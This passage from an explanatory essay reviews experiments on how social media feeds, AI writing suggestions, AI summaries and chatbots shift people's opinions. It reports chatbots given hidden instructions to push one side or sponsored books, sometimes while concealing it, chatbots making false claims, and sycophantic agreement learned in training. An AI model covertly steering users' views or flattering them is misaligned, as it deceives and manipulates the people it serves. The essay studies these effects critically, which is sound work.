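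Random assignment doesn't answer this objection, because it can't make an unusual algorithm typical. The experiment is still good evidence about Facebook in late 2020. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if people left the ordinary algorithm, because the algorithm in the study was milder and left less for a chronological feed to improve. Gauthier and colleagues point out that most research on platforms has this problem, since companies can change their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing.

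### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

To run an experiment without a platform's help, Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reorders a person's feed on X, formerly Twitter, before it appears on the screen. *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans agreed to use X through the extension for ten days. It made no changes to their feeds for the first three days. A language model then checked every political post for eight warning signs, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more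 of them in a second. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed unchanged.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. In short surveys inside the feed, participants reported about five points less anger in the first experiment and five points more in the second, but there was no detectable difference in emotions after the experiments ended.

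Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* quotes Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the study, as saying that the two-point shift is comparable to three years of change in the United States. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, because the country's growing hostility has lasted for years, while the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and can't say whether the shift lasted a month.

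Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X, and 74.2% said they had noticed nothing. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. These people had installed the extension themselves and knew they were in a study, but they still missed its aim. Jia told Northeastern Global News that the team removed nothing and only changed the order of posts. This is true of the first experiment, but in the second the extension inserted posts from other participants' feeds.

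In this study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hiding hostile posts also made no detectable difference to how long people spent on X. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostility in its feed without losing much user activity, at least in the short run.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the order X actually used, whereas the extension had used one designed by researchers. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so some participants switched the algorithm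 on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

| Share of people who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Republican priorities first | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Express anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
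| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. The shifts were 4.7 percentage points for Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, 5.5 for the investigations and 7.4 for opinions of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off made no significant difference to any of these views, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many people. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

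The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. News organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Gauthier and colleagues needed more than 268,000 posts from each feed to measure the increase in conservative posts. Someone reading 100 posts would hardly notice two or three more of them, but might well notice that there was less news.

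Elon Musk owned X by then and endorsed Trump a year later, but an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the company. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one. An algorithm that promotes popular posts could favour the right because conservative posts were popular, although that would not rule out a deliberate push.

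Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off to changes in whom people follow. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so turning the algorithm off doesn't remove the accounts people followed while using it. To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

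Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were older and better educated on average. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift in opinion also seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

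### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments doesn't explain why some found an effect and others didn't. The Facebook study lasted three months and found no change in attitudes, while a week of rearranged posts on X changed how people felt about the other party.

The change each study made to the feed probably matters more. The extension that hid hostile posts cut people's exposure to them by 91%, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. This could also be why the chronological feed on X didn't change people's feelings about the other party, while the extension, which targeted one kind of post, did.

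The Facebook study and the X study by Gauthier and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Facebook's participants switched an algorithm off, and people who did the same on X didn't change their attitudes either. The effect on X appeared only when people switched the algorithm on, which the Facebook study did not test. If the algorithm had already influenced whom Facebook's users followed, three months without it would not have undone that.

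Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because those people also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar study in 2020 found fewer votes for Trump among those who left, but the result missed the threshold set in advance.

The platforms also differ in that people use X for politics more than they use other social media, so its algorithm has more political material to rank. Until someone tests the effect of switching the algorithm on at Facebook or another platform, it will be hard to say how much of the effect is specific to X in 2023 and how much comes from feed algorithms in general.

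### How far a feed or a search page moves one person

Assumption (a) in the stories was that the influence on each person is strong. The feed experiments don't support it. Hiding or adding hostile posts moved people's feelings by about two points out of 100, and the emotional-contagion study changed about one word in a thousand that people wrote. When X users switched the algorithm on, their views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place.

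A few people may have moved much further than the average. The 5.5-point rise in the share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable could mean that about one person in eighteen changed their answer and the rest did not.

The search experiments come closer to the stories, since the biased order of results won over nearly one person in five. But the participants had barely heard of either candidate and had no other information. Real voters are in that position when they look up candidates for a school board or a county court, but few are when they choose a president.

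A seven-week experiment can't rule out that small effects add up over years of scrolling. The table from X gives weak evidence that they don't simply keep growing. After seven weeks, 25.2% of the people who had switched the algorithm on at the start of the experiment called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of those who had been using it all along. On policy priorities and Zelensky, the two groups were within a percentage point of each other. The comparison is rough because the groups had chosen different feeds to begin with, but if the algorithm's influence kept building up, the long-standing users should have been much more likely to hold these views.

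## Writing suggestions and summaries that shift the user's own view

Autocomplete tools suggest what people might write themselves, whereas feeds and search pages show them what others have written. Email programs and word processors now suggest whole phrases. When the writer pauses, a language model predicts how the text might continue and displays the prediction at the cursor, and the writer can press a key to accept it.

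### How a suggestion could become an opinion

Suppose a woman is writing to her local paper about whether the library should open on Sundays. She is mildly in favour. When she pauses after typing "Opening on Sundays would", her AI writing tool suggests "put more strain on staff who already work long hours". That seems true, so she accepts it. She adds a sentence about a librarian she knows who always looks tired. The letter now leans against Sunday opening, so she ends by asking the council to wait. When a pollster rings that evening, she remembers her letter and says she is against the idea.

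If she had never thought about the staff, the suggestion may simply have given her a new reason to change her mind, as a leaflet with the same sentence could have. But stating a position can also change a person's attitude without any new information. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, on three possible reasons. People may consciously adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or recall the arguments they used more easily afterwards.

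Someone who has learned an argument can usually state it and reconsider it. But if a woman infers her opinion from a letter containing a sentence that AI suggested, she is treating that sentence as evidence of what she thinks.

### The first large experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

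On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. About a quarter accepted no suggestions. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People who wrote quickly were more affected, but the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

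The essays alone would be weak evidence of a change in opinion, because a bored participant might accept any suggestion to finish sooner. So Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed participants' opinions afterwards. In that survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 when X users switched the algorithm on.

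The researchers waited until the end to ask what participants had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant seems to have shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, as the essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment did.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect. They expect arguments to win people over gradually, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because a writer may accept the assistant's first suggestion before her own opinion changes.

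### The same arguments as a list

A better test gives people the arguments without the autocomplete. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) did this in the first of two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and the researchers registered their plans for both in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results later.

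As Dolan describes it, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second had an assistant that favoured testing and offered phrases of about 24 words. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone, while reading the list had a weaker effect.

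Writing with the assistant therefore had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people building the biased views into their own text. That is plausible, but people with the assistant may also have paid more attention to the arguments than people given a list. A list is easy to skim, whereas a suggestion appears where the writer is looking, when she needs an idea. In the 2023 experiment, according to *Reactive Writers*, people with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their essay and had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of them. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by showing people the arguments one at a time, at each pause in their writing, without letting them insert the text.

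About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They may still have come to believe what they wrote, because a suggestion can influence a text without appearing in it. *Reactive Writers* sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions into 20 topics, such as loneliness or bullying. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay, and multiplied the odds that people wrote about it in their own words by 1.65.

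Some of this link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the assistant continues whatever they have begun. Someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* are better evidence that the suggestions influence writers. One person said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Another found the suggestions too positive and wrote against them, but was still answering points the assistant had raised.

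The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. People with the biased assistant moved towards its position, and those without it did not.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the death penalty task. A participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion supplies both a position and an argument for it, so the experiment doesn't show which had more influence.

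### Why warnings did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

One possible reason is that people can discard a story once they learn it is false, but a woman who learns that her assistant is biased can't easily tell what to discard. Some of the reasons in her letter may be good, and some of the words are her own. To correct for the bias, she would need to know what she would have written without the assistant. The people who spotted the biased search rankings in Epstein and Robertson's experiment had a similar problem, since they couldn't know what they would have thought after seeing a fair ranking.

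Some warnings may still help. With about 1,100 people divided among several groups and four topics, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Smith and colleagues greatly reduced a chatbot's influence by labelling its tactics during the conversation, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear beside the suggestions.

The failure of the later warning is also a problem for the researchers, because they explain their experiments to participants afterwards partly to undo any harm. Jakesch and colleagues sent their participants such an explanation, and the 1,469 people who completed it took a median of 109 seconds. If it worked no better than the later warning, it may have informed them without changing their opinions back.

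### Summaries that come before the evidence

An AI summary can influence people before they write or decide anything, because it condenses the material they would use to form an opinion. Search engines now often place one above their results, and Amazon places one above customer reviews.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and further when the summary was at the top of the page rather than in the middle. Only the summaries about harms clearly affected support for related policies.

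In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people know how much a summary has influenced them. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description of each product. Half then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it, both from 1 to 5.

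The researchers measured actual influence as the change in rating just after someone saw a text, counting a change in the text's direction as positive. Suppose a man gives the camera a 4 after the description, a 2 after a negative summary and a 3 after positive reviews. The summary has moved his rating two points and the reviews one, so the summary is the stronger influence. The researchers measured stated influence by having participants rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness at the end. If the man ranks the reviews above the summary, he seems to have underestimated the summary's influence.

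Participants ranked the summary as a stronger influence than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that it was stronger in 27% to 28%. The true figure may be higher, because the paper gives almost the same percentage for just the cases in which people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more. The paper's other numbers imply that people correctly ranked the summary higher in another 10% or 11%. If all these percentages are shares of the same set of cases, the summary was the stronger influence in nearly 39%.

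There are better reasons to doubt that people were wrong about themselves. Suppose the man reads a negative summary and then negative reviews. His rating drops from 4 to 2 after the summary and stays there after the reviews. The method attributes none of this drop to the reviews, although they might have had the same effect if he had read them first. He could reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they confirmed the summary with details from real buyers. Helpfulness also differs from influence, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

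The study's findings about the order of information are more convincing. Summaries influenced people much more when they came before the reviews than after them, while reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Shoppers therefore have some protection from a misleading summary only if they also read the reviews.

### Deliberate bias, paid volunteers and a single sitting

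All these experiments used deliberately slanted text. Wang and colleagues reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus. They acknowledge that actual summaries tend to be more measured.

When someone argued strongly against the view that Jakesch and colleagues had set up their language model to promote, the model tended to follow the writer, so the researchers made their program insert a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant may therefore reinforce people's existing views more often than it changes them. Like the search experiments, these studies show what a company could do rather than what existing tools do.

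The participants were mostly paid volunteers recruited online. Those in the 2023 experiment earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, which gave them a reason to hurry, and the fastest writers produced the most slanted essays. But people answering emails at work are often in a hurry too. Jakesch and colleagues had also chosen a topic on which few people have fixed opinions. The later experiment partly addresses this concern by including the death penalty, on which many Americans already have firm views.

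None of these studies measured how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people weeks before they wrote but not weeks afterwards, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the effect they found was probably temporary. People might hold an opinion longer if they have published it under their own names, since friends may ask them to defend it, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether daily use of the same assistant would strengthen the effect or whether people would learn to ignore its suggestions.

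These gaps make it hard to predict political consequences. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. That may be true of a very close race, but an average shift of half a point after one essay doesn't show how many people would vote differently.

### Whether anybody notices

Assumption (b) in the stories was that nobody notices the influence. In these experiments, people generally knew they were using a writing assistant. Most did not notice its aim, but a sizeable minority did. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. In the later experiments, according to Science News, about three-quarters of people with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable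 and balanced.

The question may have missed some people who noticed that the suggestions all favoured one side, because it combined two things. Someone could notice this and still find the suggestions reasonable.

People were also poor at recognising the effect on themselves. In the 2023 study, only 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* denied any influence because they had rejected some of the suggestions. Another saw that their essay had moved away from their neutral position but "was fine with it", since they could have changed it back.

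The slant of a widely used tool is therefore unlikely to stay completely secret. If a million people used an assistant as slanted as the one from 2023, and half of them agreed with the slant, about 200,000 would find its suggestions unbalanced. But three-quarters of those 200,000 would be people who disagreed with the slant, so the company could dismiss their complaints as partisan, and most users who agreed with it would sincerely say they had seen nothing wrong.

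## Chatbots that persuade in conversation

A chatbot can ask people why they disagree and respond to their reasons, whereas a writing assistant only suggests phrases. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots that argue openly for one side. A few have given a chatbot a hidden aim, such as selling a particular book, and others have tested whether chatbots favor one side without being told to.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

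*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

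Part of the effect came from the conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message from it.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Training a model specifically to persuade also helped. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o, so someone can build a persuasive chatbot without the help of a leading AI company.

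Telling the model what participants thought, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no detectable advantage when GPT-4 tailored its messages to each reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring. Unlike the British experiments, it found no clear advantage from interactive messages either.

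Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved them less than either.

The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The model may have run out of true claims when it had to make 25 in a few minutes. The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

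### Voters in three elections

Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move than opinions about policies. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. They asked participants how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

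Participants chatted with the bots for about six minutes. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who met the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on average, and Harris supporters who met the pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards him. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that supporters of the other side moved by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, and that a third of the American effect remained after a month. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of what there was to say about Trump.

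Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that roughly one in 10 voters in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. In one trial, telling the chatbots not to use facts and evidence cut their persuasiveness by about half. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

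Myers and Rosenbluth also report that a short conversation was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that advertisements worked at least as well as a chatbot when both were tested in the same experiment. They had 5,267 people talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch something unrelated. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

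The two results may differ because a presidential advertisement tells people little that is new about a candidate they already know, whereas one about tuition fees for immigrants may give them a new argument. The chatbot also had instructions to build rapport and show compassion. In the British experiments, a similar approach did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told people that it was human or that it was an AI.

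### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether a chatbot argues better than a skilled person, which a comparison with advertisements doesn't show. AI systems and people tried to change British participants' minds about the same ten policies in typed conversations. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

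| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them used a tool in two four-hour sessions that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These sessions did not clearly improve their results.

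The AI won largely because it writes so much so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A face-to-face conversation would remove much of this advantage, and canvassers could also use their voices and expressions, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would beat them on a doorstep.

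The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

People were poor at telling when they had heard something false. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade them therefore doesn't protect people from false claims they can't check.

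Most of the effect on opinions wore off. After 5 to 10 months, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous to the charity.

### From a conversation to an electorate

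All these experiments measured the effect on people who had agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most research on AI measures only acceptance.

Suppose a mayoral candidate launches a chatbot in a city of 500,000 voters. If 10,000 of them talk to it and it wins over one in 25, as in the American experiment, the candidate gains 400 votes, or 0.08% of the electorate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who choose to talk to a candidate's chatbot are often supporters already.

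Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. However, getting a million people to discuss immigration with a chatbot is much harder than buying a million views of an advertisement. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

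About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would not have to invite them to a debate, because they already ask it about their savings, their health and sometimes how to vote.

The stories are therefore more accurate about the strength of chatbots' influence than about the strength of feeds' influence. A conversation with a chatbot about policy moved people's opinions by about 10 points, while rearranging hostile posts on X moved feelings by about two. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed the AI's position supported it after one conversation, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. But these were mostly opinions about policies, and the average effect had mostly disappeared within a year. ELOPe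 and Tilly influence people every day, and none of these experiments tested daily conversations with the same persuasive chatbot. Such conversations might keep the effect from fading, or they might teach people to distrust the chatbot.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when people don't know a chatbot's goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, they asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Their program randomly made one in five of the books it displayed "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

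Participants used either a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers varied how strongly the chatbot promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
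|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference by itself. The large effect appeared when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and it was similar for all five language models in the experiment. The chatbots praised sponsored books, linked them to the shopper's tastes, and made the others sound less appealing. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. A shopper who reads that a rival novel "can feel slow in places" may take this for honest advice.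 However, each chatbot chose its tactics in response to the shopper, so the correlation doesn't prove that making the alternatives less appealing caused the choice.

The chatbot had about half as much influence when it hid its persuasion. The openly pushy chatbot led to about 41 more sponsored choices per 100 people than the 20 expected by chance, and the subtle one led to about 21 more. To avoid suspicion, the subtle chatbot wrote less about the sponsored books and described the others more fairly. The share of people who reported any bias was 14.6% with the subtle chatbot, down from 22.3% with the pushy one. For every 100 customers, a shop using the subtle chatbot would therefore lose about 20 sales to keep about eight people from becoming suspicious, which would make sense only if suspicion were very expensive.

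The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues' labels on a manipulative chatbot worked much better, perhaps because they named its tactics. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone paid to promote the book, but not that the chatbot has been unfair to the book beside it.

Detection accuracy was only 35.1% even among people who had seen these labels. Many of them may have read the label without thinking of it as bias. This makes the measure harder to interpret in the other groups too, where some people may have noticed a sales pitch and considered it normal.

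After choosing, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book barely changed among people who had used the search page, but fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots.

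Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, because most people who kept their book still wanted it. This evidence is fairly weak. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so few of them can have felt strongly about their choice. The 5-point fall also means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. People who had seen the warning and labels were just as likely to do so, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they later wanted to know.

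The stories assume that nobody notices hidden influence, and in this shop most people didn't. More than three-quarters of those who met the openly pushy chatbot reported no bias. The subtle chatbot was noticed even less, with 14.6% of its users suspecting it. The paper's figures imply that about 12% of people with the search page also reported bias, although it hardly affected their choices. It would therefore be hard to tell from reports of bias alone that the subtle chatbot had doubled sponsored choices.

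People who suspected the subtle chatbot were right about 68% of the books they named, compared with 24% for those who suspected the search page. An investigator would learn more by asking customers which products the chatbot had pushed than by asking whether it was biased.

### Advice that fits the person

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found that advice can change a decision without changing what people think of the adviser. They had 240 people rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose companies for which any order was defensible and decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for.

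The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. For some participants, the AI matched its conversational style to their personality, and for some, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. For example, it might present the same figures as evidence of stability to a cautious man near retirement, and as evidence of growth to a young woman with ambitious plans.

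Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their rankings. But 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking when the AI tailored its arguments to them, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. They felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI detectably higher on correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence or likeability. A company relying on satisfaction surveys would have no reason to suspect its chatbot had become more persuasive.

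The effect was only partly unnoticed, since people recognised the personalisation and felt its influence. They may also have been right to change their minds, because a point about risk matters more to someone near retirement. With 120 people in each half of the comparison, the study could have missed small changes in how they rated the AI.

The result seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which personal information added less than a point. One explanation is that whether an investment is suitable depends partly on the person's circumstances, whereas someone's age is often irrelevant to whether a policy is good. People often ask chatbots for advice that depends on their own situation, and the political experiments may underestimate how much personal information adds to persuasion in those conversations.

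### Agreement that nobody ordered

A chatbot can also influence people because of how its developers trained it, without instructions like those given to the pushy bookseller. If the people who rate its answers during training prefer agreement to correction, it will learn to agree with users, even if no one at the company wanted that. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

A chatbot can reinforce people's existing views without saying anything false. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the new bypass is a waste of money, and her neighbour asks whether it will finally fix the traffic. The chatbot gives her accurate figures on cost overruns and him accurate figures on journey times, and both become surer of what they already thought. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, told NPR that users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning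 more about the world".

Batista described a risk without reporting an experiment. The American election study offers some support, because a chatbot that shared people's preference made them slightly more committed to their candidate. But that chatbot had instructions to campaign, and an ordinary one that merely agrees with its user might have less effect.

The effects of flattery would also be easy to miss in opinion polls. If a chatbot moved every supporter of the bypass two points up and every opponent two points down, and the two groups were the same size, the two sides would be further apart but the town's average opinion would not change.

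### ChatGPT before and after the midterms

Ordinary chatbots gave some outdated or inaccurate answers to voters' questions about the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit. In October, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of these answers from Anthropic's Claude were outdated or inaccurate, as were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

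Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, the connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the two versions of Claude and found similar results. A chatbot error like this could cause someone to lose their vote without changing their opinions.

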